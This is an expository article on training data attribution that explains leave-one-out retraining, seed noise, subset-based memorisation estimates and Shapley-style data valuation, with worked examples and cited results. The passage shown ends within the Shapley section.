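# Leave-one-out, Shapley values, datamodels and influence functions: what they measure and what they miss about training

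## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Training data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. If an image classifier labels huskies as wolves, or a chatbot repeats a false rumour, a developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. People also use attribution to clean datasets, choose data for further training and decide what a contributor's data is worth. The input or behaviour being explained is called the query. Four well-known attribution methods are leave-one-out retraining, Shapley values, datamodels and influence functions. All four give each training example a score, but they define contribution differently and can rank the same examples differently.

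### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. A training example often pairs an input with the output the model should give, such as a photograph with its label or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The loss, written $\ell(\theta, z)$, measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small across the training set.

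The search starts from random values, the random initialisation, and proceeds in steps. At each step the training program draws a small group of examples, a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of the loss on each one. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to every parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program therefore moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest version, the update at step $t$ is

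$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $B_t$ is the mini-batch and $\eta_t$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most developers now use a more elaborate rule called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and scales the step separately for each parameter.

One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Small image classifiers usually train for many epochs. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) notes that large language models often train for only one. In that case, each example enters a single update. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.

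An example directly changes the model only through its gradient in the training steps that include it, but each update also changes the parameters used to compute every later gradient. By the end of training, the contributions of different examples have mixed, and the final parameters don't record which example caused which change. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that computing one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution.

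The result of training also depends on chance. Two runs on the same data will normally end at different parameters because they start from different initial values and draw the examples in a different order. Fixing both still leaves small differences from rounding and from how graphics processors schedule arithmetic. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these differences affect even direct retraining, though they found them small compared with the errors of the estimators they tested.

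### The counterfactual question

Most attribution methods start from a counterfactual question about how the model would behave if the example had been absent from training. To quantify this, they summarise the model's behaviour as a number called the utility, written $v(S)$ for a model trained on a subset $S$ of the data. The utility might be accuracy on a test set, or the loss on a single query, negated so that higher is better.

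Anyone who wants to compute how a training example influences a model must first settle several things, including which behaviour of the model to measure. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists targets that range from the loss on one test input to the probability a language model gives to a passage. The query, meaning the input on which the behaviour is measured, can even be the training example itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that two research groups independently defined memorisation as the influence of an example on the model's performance on that same example. The choice of query matters because an example that helps with one query may hurt with another. Researchers call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents, and these labels apply only with respect to a particular query.

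Influence also depends on the unit being removed. Most work scores individual examples, but the unit can also be a single token (a word or part of one), a group of examples or an entire data source. The scores of individual examples do not simply add up to the score of the group. For example, removing one of fifty nearly identical photographs of a penguin changes little, because the model can learn the same thing from the other forty-nine, but removing all fifty may leave it unable to recognise a penguin. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the joint effect of related examples tends to exceed the sum of their separate effects.

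We can also measure an example's influence by keeping it in the training set and changing its weight. Training usually minimises an average in which each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$, and removing an example sets its weight to zero. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972) proposed lowering the weight very slightly instead and taking the derivative of the result with respect to the weight. Multiplying that derivative by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of full removal.

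The average of ten numbers shows how reweighting compares with removal. Suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. Deleting it leaves nine numbers that sum to 36, so the average falls to 4, a change of $-1$. The derivative of the average with respect to the weight of the 14 is $14 - 5 = 9$, and multiplying by $-1/10$ predicts a change of $-0.9$. With a thousand numbers, the same method would be off by 0.1% of the true change. Reweighting an average therefore approximates removal well when the dataset is reasonably large. It is much harder to tell whether this holds for a neural network, because nothing guarantees that the network responds even roughly linearly to a change in an example's weight.

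The remaining choice is whether to measure influence in the training run that actually happened, with its particular initialisation and data order, or on average over all the runs that might have happened. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this average "expected influence". It is useful to an attacker who plants malicious examples in a public dataset and cannot know how the victim's training program will shuffle them, and to a developer deciding what data to collect for the next model. Someone investigating why one deployed model misbehaved has more reason to care about the run that produced it.

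An example's influence in one training run can differ greatly from its average influence across runs. *f-INE* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for influence under training randomness, describes existing estimates as extremely sensitive to the random seed, initialisation, batch size and shuffling. A developer who deletes data that scored low in one run may therefore see performance drop in the next. Averaging across runs can also miss an example's influence, because the example can make training less repeatable while barely changing the average outcome. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats influence as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes across runs.

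### Two families of static estimator

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and datamodels are retraining-based methods, which train the model again on altered datasets and compare the results. Leave-one-out drops a single example from the full set. The Shapley value averages an example's contribution over subsets of every size. A datamodel is built by training on many random subsets and fitting a regression that predicts the model's output from which examples are present. These methods don't require knowledge of the model's inner workings, so they apply to both decision trees and neural networks. The obstacle is the amount of computation they need. *Concept Influence* (2026), a study of attribution in language models, describes it as prohibitive for leave-one-out and Shapley values even with small models.

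Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the model would respond to a small change in one example's weight. They use only the gradients and curvature of the loss at the final parameters. The standard derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum, but deep networks do not meet these conditions.

Both families are static in the sense that they give each example one score for the finished model, regardless of when the example was used in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this timing affects what a model learns from an example. Retraining-based methods run the whole course of training many times but compare only the end results, while one-point methods don't use the course of training at all. Hammoudeh and Lowd reserve "static" for gradient methods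 that use only the final parameters, but the wider sense, which includes retraining, is the relevant one for comparing these four methods.

### From regression to neural networks

These ideas are older than modern machine learning. In 1972, Jaeckel wanted to measure the uncertainty of an estimate. The ordinary jackknife does this by omitting each observation in turn, recomputing the estimate and seeing how much it changes. Jaeckel showed that for many estimates the derivative version gives the same answer in large samples. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the same derivative to study robustness, meaning how much a small contamination of the data can change an estimate. The name "influence function" comes from this line of work.

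Deletion got its best-known treatment from R. Dennis Cook, a statistician at the University of Minnesota. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to know which data points a fitted regression depended on. The natural approach is to delete each point and fit again, which for $n$ points means $n + 1$ regressions. Cook showed that a little algebra gives the same answer from the original fit alone:

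$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p} \cdot \frac{V(\hat{Y}_i)}{V(R_i)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $t_i$ is the point's residual (its distance from the fitted value) divided by the residual's standard error. The ratio on the right compares the variance of the fitted value with the variance of the residual, and is large for points whose position lets them strongly affect the fit.

Cook tried the measure on a dataset that relates US employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest standardised residual was 1956, but its $D$ was only 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, with a $D$ of 0.61. Its residual was smaller, but its values for the economic variables gave it more pull on the fit. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. The point a model depends on most may therefore not be the one it fits worst, and this is also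 true of neural networks.

In a working paper from the same year, *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, Welsch and Kuh (1977) worried that economists with large computers no longer looked closely at their data. They proposed perturbing the inputs of a regression and watching how the outputs changed, and they derived the effect of a data point by both deletion and differentiation. For a point with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its pull on its own fitted value, the derivative at full weight equals the deletion effect multiplied by $1 - h$. The two therefore nearly agree when $h$ is close to zero, but the derivative misses almost the whole effect when $h$ is close to one. In the average of ten numbers above, each number has leverage 1/10, which is why the derivative gave 0.9 where deletion gave 1. Welsch and Kuh emphasised deletion, partly because it was easier to grasp. They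 also warned that checking one row at a time can overlook influential groups, and that such cases are easy to construct.

This is relatively easy in linear regression. The fit has a single best answer when the explanatory variables are not redundant, the order of the data doesn't matter, and the effect of deleting an example has an exact formula. Neural networks have none of these properties, and researchers brought the methods to them separately. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, by treating training examples as the players. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) revived Jaeckel's idea as a fast substitute for repeatedly refitting a model under different weights.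 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in *Datamodels* (2022). A tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Data Attribution at Scale*, later gave the shared problem a statistical name, "weighted refitting", which means predicting what the fitted model would be if the weights on the data were different.

### A training set with three examples

A small case shows how the methods differ. Suppose the training set has three examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are identical and $c$ is different. Suppose also that training is deterministic, so each subset produces one model and one utility.

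| Training subset $S$ | Utility $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| no examples | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.6 |
| $b$ | 0.6 |
| $a, b$ | 0.6 |
| $c$ | 0.3 |
| $a, c$ | 0.9 |
| $b, c$ | 0.9 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.9 |

The table covers every possible training set, so we don't need to estimate anything about the models. The credit $a$, $b$ and $c$ should each get for the final 0.9 still depends on how we define a contribution.

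## Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to assign credit is to remove one example from the full training set, train again and see how much worse the model does. If $D$ is the full training set, the leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D \setminus \{i\}$ is the training set without that example. A positive effect means that the example helped, and a negative one means that it did harm. If the utility is the negated loss on a query, the effect equals the query's loss after the removal minus its loss before. The formula compares finished models, although researchers can make the same comparison at successive checkpoints.

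In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) illustrate a harmful example with four chairs. The chairs weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and stand 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair will be about 95 cm tall. The three heavier chairs lie exactly on a line, so without the 3 kg chair the prediction is 100 cm. If the 10 kg chair is 100 cm tall, including the 3 kg chair made the prediction about 5 cm worse.

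### Redundant examples

In the three-example table above, removing $a$ leaves the utility at 0.9, so the leave-one-out effect of $a$ is 0. The same is true of $b$. Removing $c$ lowers the utility to 0.6, so its effect is 0.3. But removing $a$ and $b$ together would lower the utility to 0.3, so their joint effect is 0.6, twice that of $c$. Leave-one-out misses this because it removes only one copy at a time, and the other remains in the training set.

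The copies don't have to be exact. K and Søgaard draw a classifier with two similar training points near its decision boundary, the line where it switches from one label to the other. Removing either point alone hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. They point out that this happens even in convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

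A score of zero therefore means that removing only that example doesn't change the measured result. The model may still have learned something from it.

*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports a similar weakness on 22 real datasets, using models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Leave-one-out by definition identifies the single most influential example, but it did poorly at picking the set of examples that most influenced a prediction. Redundancy may not be the only reason. Removing one or a few examples often changed the structure of the trees, and methods that treat the structure as fixed picked better sets.

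### The cost of retraining

If training is deterministic, scoring every example takes $n + 1$ training runs: one on the full set and one for each example left out. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. One run took about four hours on a graphics processor of the time. At that rate, 50,001 runs would take one processor almost 23 years.

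The runs are independent, so a developer with many processors can do them in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that anyone who saves all the models can score a new query without further training, by running each saved model on it. This requires storing $n$ extra copies of the parameters.

For some simple models, the leave-one-out effect can be calculated quickly and exactly without retraining. These include means, linear regressions and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Jia and colleagues that substitutes a nearest-neighbour classifier for a neural network and runs it on features from a pretrained network. Jia and colleagues found that its rankings resembled those from real retraining.

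### Noise from the random seed

With a neural network, one retraining per example isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random initialisation and the order of the data. Write $v(S, \xi)$ for the utility of a model trained on subset $S$ with seed $\xi$. The expected leave-one-out effect is

$$\bar{\Delta}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[v(D, \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[v(D \setminus \{i\}, \xi)]$$

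where $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$ is the average over seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes this quantity as the average treatment effect of removing the example, the statistician's term for the average difference that an intervention makes.

Leave-one-out effects are hard to measure because removing one example from a large training set often changes a network less than changing the seed does. Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain example raises it by 0.01 on average. Averaging $R$ independent runs with the example and $R$ without it estimates this effect with a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing that to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs of each kind. The full-data runs can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own 800 runs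 without it.

K and Søgaard measured how much this affects single retrainings. They trained small image classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s (MNIST, 1,000 training images) and As from Bs (CoMNIST, about 800). They computed every leave-one-out effect on 200 test images, then did so again after changing one aspect of training. Each time, the models with and without an example started from the same initialisation. The table gives the average correlation between the two sets of effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

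| What changed between the two measurements | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.014 |

The scores of the most influential examples were hardly more stable. When the initialisation changed, the top tenths from the two measurements shared 19% of their examples on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%. These classifiers were right on 95% to 100% of inputs, so most single removals probably made almost no difference, and the rankings were mostly noise.

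K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out can't serve as the gold standard for judging other attribution methods. Stability is not a sufficient standard either. Several gradient-based scores agreed far better across seeds, but the most stable of them did worst at finding harmful examples that K and Søgaard had planted in the training data.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated each leave-one-out effect as a random variable and tested whether its average was distinguishable from zero. They used 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained with ten seeds on the full set and again for each removal, keeping the last five checkpoints of every run, so each comparison had 50 models on each side. They then computed a p-value for every pair of training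 and test images. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large an average effect, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

When the initialisation varied, the mean p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When only the composition of the mini-batches varied, it fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise. The exact values should be treated with some caution because five checkpoints from one run are not independent samples. A well-calibrated test should also average about 0.5 if no example had any effect, so 0.692 is suspiciously high.

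The comparison between models is more informative. On MNIST with a fixed initialisation, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger and more complex type of image model. The pattern for training set size was less regular, as the noise first grew with more data, then shrank, apparently because each individual effect had become small.

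In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect, though such pairs were rare. They advise trusting attribution scores only for these pairs, which means looking at the variance of an effect as well as its mean. But finding the reliable pairs takes the same repeated retraining.

### Averaging over seeds

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* responds to these results by describing leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". The expected effect is well defined even if a single run doesn't show it, and a low correlation between predicted and measured effects may reflect noise in the measurement more than a fault in the prediction.

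The paper tests this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. It uses unrolling, which differentiates through the sequence of training updates, to predict the network's outputs after removing a single training example. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual retrained models. It rose as the researchers averaged over more seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The full-data and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on matching seeds between runs. The differences between their average outputs were tiny, but real and predictable.

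How many seeds are enough depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on random subsets of the data and compared the variance between seeds with the variance between subsets. The median ratio, $\lambda$, was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for one trained on Wikipedia text. Averaging $R$ seeds divides the noise variance by $R$, so a method whose true correlation with the expected outputs is $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

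$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score about 0.48 against single runs and 0.77 against averages of five.

Those ratios come from subsets that differ in many examples at once. If the effects of single examples added up, the variance due to one typical example in a set of tens of thousands would be thousands of times smaller, but the noise would be just as large. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise variance from repeated runs on the same subset and correct the correlation for it. This correction cut the number of retrainings needed to judge an attribution method across many subsets by a factor of two to five, but it doesn't recover the effect of any one example from a handful of runs.

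Removing examples one at a time still takes a lot of compute, even at small scale. With 50 seeds for each removal, scoring every example in a training set of 1,000 would take 50,050 training runs, including 50 on the full set.

### Reusing models trained on random subsets

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang found a way to average that needs less computation, while studying why image classifiers memorise some of their training data. They defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. The influence of a training example on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image instead. Both quantities are expected leave-one-out effects with accuracy as the utility. Estimating them directly for $n$ training examples with a standard error of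 $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, or about five million for 50,000 examples and an error of 0.1.

Their solution was to leave out many examples at once. They drew $t$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_t$, each with 70% of the training set, and trained one model on each. The estimated effect of example $i$ is the average utility of the models that saw it minus the average utility of those that didn't:

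$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{k:\, i \in S_k} v(S_k) \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{k:\, i \notin S_k} v(S_k)$$

The other training examples vary at random among the models on both sides of the comparison, so their effects tend to cancel. Every model also contributes to every example's score. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 were trained on any given image and 1,200 were not.

Feldman and Zhang proved that the mean squared error of this kind of estimate is at most

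$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the smaller of the two shares, here 0.3. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the bound. For 4,000 models the typical error is at most about 0.035, whether there are a thousand examples or a million. At four hours per model this comes to 16,000 hours, less than two years on one processor, compared with 23 years for a single noisy leave-one-out pass.

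This estimate gives the average effect of adding an example to a random training set 70% of the original size, which can differ from the effect in the full set. Larger subsets would be closer to the full set, but fewer models would be trained without the example. An error of 0.035 is small enough to detect that a model gets an image right 60% more often after training on it, but too large to detect an effect of 0.001.

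Feldman and Zhang found many strong effects. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. The highly memorised images included mislabelled photographs and unusual ones that helped the model with similar test images.

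Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the models had memorised the training image and it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Pairs with scores above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Retraining confirmed that the estimates had identified real effects on specific predictions. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained 100 times, accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.06% to 73.52%.

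They also tried a shortcut that kept the features of one fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The network had already memorised the images in its earlier layers, which the shortcut didn't retrain.

Averaging over random subsets also restores part of the credit that copies lose under leave-one-out. In the three-example table, adding $a$ to a training set that holds only $b$ gains nothing, but adding it to one that holds only $c$ gains 0.6. With training sets of two, the average effect of $a$ is therefore 0.3, and $b$ and $c$ have the same average. If each subset holds a random 70% of a large dataset, an example with one exact copy gets about 30% of the pair's joint effect, because the copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets.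 With two other copies the share falls to 9%, and with forty-nine it is practically zero.

This affects how to read one of Feldman and Zhang's main findings, that most of the strongly influenced test images depended on a single training image. If three interchangeable training images had supported a test image, none of them could have scored above 0.09, so the search would have missed all three. The credit that copies receive depends on subset size, and Feldman and Zhang had to pick one. Brophy and colleagues therefore describe Feldman and Zhang's estimator as a simplified version of the Shapley value, which averages over all subset sizes.

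## Shapley values for training data

The Shapley value removes the need to pick one subset size. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data, treating the examples as players in a game and the trained model's performance as their score.

For a training set $D$ of $n$ examples, the Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

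The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the subset $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the marginal contributions within each size and then averages the results over the $n$ possible sizes.

There is an equivalent definition that is easier to work with. Put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and credit each example with the change it causes. The Shapley value is an example's average credit over all possible orders. The three-example table has six:

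| Order | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Credit to $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $b, a, c$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $b, c, a$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $c, a, b$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $c, b, a$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Leave-one-out assigned the copies $a$ and $b$ values of zero. With Shapley values, whichever copy is added first receives the full 0.6, so each copy's average is 0.3. The three values add up to 0.9, the utility of the full training set.

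### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the earnings satisfies four conditions, or axioms. For training data they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole gain from training on the data.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same value. Exact copies therefore get equal credit.
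- Null player: an example that never changes the utility, whichever subset it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if the utility is a sum of several utilities, an example's value is the sum of its values for each. A developer can therefore compute values for each query separately and add them up for a whole test set.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the last three axioms and state that these determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. But leave-one-out also satisfies those three, so efficiency is needed to single out the Shapley value. Leave-one-out violates efficiency in the example, where its scores add up to 0.3 instead of 0.9.

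### Truncated Monte Carlo

Computing the formula exactly means training a model on every subset, and 30 examples already have more than a billion subsets. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders instead. Their algorithm, truncated Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Train on the full set and record the test score. Resample the test set to see how much this score varies by chance, and use that variation as a tolerance.
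2. Shuffle the training examples.
3. Add them one at a time, retraining each time, and credit each example with the change in score.
4. Once the score is within the tolerance of the full-set score, stop retraining and give the remaining examples in that order zero credit.
5. Repeat with new shuffles, averaging each example's credits until the averages settle.

Truncation saves a lot of computation because examples added late usually change the score very little. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 to 0.995. In a separate test, Ghorbani and Zou computed credits for only the first quarter of each order, and the resulting ranking correlated with the untruncated one at about 0.8.

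The method is still expensive. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a bound on the number of shuffles that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ for every example with probability $1 - \delta$:

$$T = \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Here $r$ is the width of the range of possible marginal contributions. If the utility is accuracy, they lie between $-1$ and $1$, so $r = 2$. For 1,000 examples, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 8,500 shuffles, or 8.5 million training runs without truncation. Even that error is too large to be useful, because 1,000 values that add up to at most 1 average at most 0.001. The bound covers the worst case, and real contributions vary much less, but it helps explain why researchers mostly compute Shapley values for small models and datasets.

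Ghorbani and Zou also tried Gradient Shapley, a version that needs less computation. It makes a single pass through each shuffled dataset, updating the model on one example at a time and crediting each example with the resulting change in performance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with those from truncated Monte Carlo for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, but only 0.62 for a small image network.

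To test whether the values reflect data quality, Ghorbani and Zou flipped some labels in three datasets and inspected the examples in order, starting with the lowest value. They found the flipped labels sooner with Shapley values than with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but was close to random inspection for a naive Bayes spam filter and the image network.

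### An exact method for nearest neighbours

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Jia and colleagues found a way to compute Shapley values exactly without training on any subsets. Sort the training examples by their distance from the query, with example 1 the nearest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label for the query and 0 if it doesn't. The utility of a subset is the number of correct labels among its $K$ nearest examples, divided by $K$. The Shapley values are then

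$$\phi_n = \frac{c_n}{n}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}$$

The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. The farthest example gets a vote only when fewer than $K$ others are present, which gives the first formula. The second formula compares two adjacent examples in the sorted list. If they have the same label, swapping one for the other never changes the utility, so their values are equal. If their labels differ, the swap changes the utility by $1/K$ only when fewer than $K$ closer examples are present, which has probability $\min(K, i)/i$ in a random order.

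Take $K = 1$ and four training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The farthest has a Shapley value of 0. The third has $0 + 1/3 = 1/3$, the second $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and the nearest $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. Leave-one-out gives the nearest example 1 and the others 0, because the nearest alone decides the prediction. The third example has a positive Shapley value because it would make the prediction right if the two closer examples were missing.

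The slowest step is sorting the examples for each query. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million examples, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) changed the utility function without adding computation, and the new version detected mislabelled data better on most datasets.

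These Shapley values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and another model trained on the same data may depend on different examples. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for ten cancer-prediction tasks. The centres' rankings under a nearest-neighbour model and under logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.32, and the correlation was negative for one cancer.

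### Cheaper estimates for other models

For other models, researchers have recently tried to get more information from each training run. Plain Monte Carlo uses each sampled comparison to score only one example. Another approach, similar to Feldman and Zhang's, reuses every trained model to score every example. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a drawback of reuse. Its variance depends on the size of the utilities themselves, whereas the variance of plain Monte Carlo depends on the differences in utility between neighbouring subsets, which are usually small. The paper's method fits a regression to the utilities and applies reuse to the regression's errors, which are smaller than the original utilities.

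*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind the nearest-neighbour method to other models in which only some training examples affect a given query. In a decision tree, for example, these are the examples in the same leaf as the query. The algorithm ignores the others and trains on each distinct subset of relevant examples only once, even if several queries need it. Ignoring an example $u$ can change the value of a relevant example $z$ by at most half of $u$'s greatest effect on $z$'s marginal contribution, because $u$ comes before $z$ in half of all orders. Most large neural networks are highly non-convex or densely coupled, and Yang and colleagues warn that such models may not have this kind of locality.

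In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a second neural network, called an explainer, to predict the Shapley values for any query. Training the explainer still requires many models trained on subsets of the data, but scoring a new query then needs no retraining. To save more time, they stop training the subset models after a few epochs or treat groups of examples as single players. They report that this makes explainer training more than 100 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining altogether by adding up gradient-based scores during a single training run.

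### Weighting subset sizes differently

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Dropping the efficiency axiom allows other weightings, and game theorists call any score that satisfies the remaining three axioms a semivalue. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest subsets.

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, introduced a family of semivalues with two adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of the weight that goes to subsets of size $s$ is

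$$\binom{n-1}{s} \frac{B(s + \beta,\; n - 1 - s + \alpha)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function from probability theory. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value, and raising $\alpha$ moves weight towards small subsets.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, adapted a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf published in the 1960s. It gives equal weight to every subset:

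$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

There are far more medium-sized subsets than very small or very large ones. With 1,000 training examples, more than 99% of the weight falls on subsets of 450 to 550 examples.

The three-example case shows the effect of the weights:

| Score | Weight on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
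|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.3 |

Example $c$ adds 0.3 to any subset, so its score is the same under any weighting. Each copy scores highly when most of the weight is on small subsets, because the other copy is then usually missing.

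Kwon and Zou give more weight to small subsets because contributions to large ones are noisy. Adding an example usually changes a model less the more data it already has, so the contributions to large subsets are tiny and hard to tell apart. They trained classifiers on datasets of 200 examples, a tenth of which were mislabelled. Correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones to small subsets, but the two groups overlapped for subsets of more than about 150 examples.

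Kwon and Zou used the scores to find flipped labels in 15 datasets with logistic regression. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and flags few correct ones. Beta Shapley with parameters 16 and 1 averaged 0.458, the ordinary Shapley value 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. But when they removed low-value examples one by one from the full dataset, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than the others. They attribute this to the weight it gives to large subsets, which matter more when removal starts from the full dataset.

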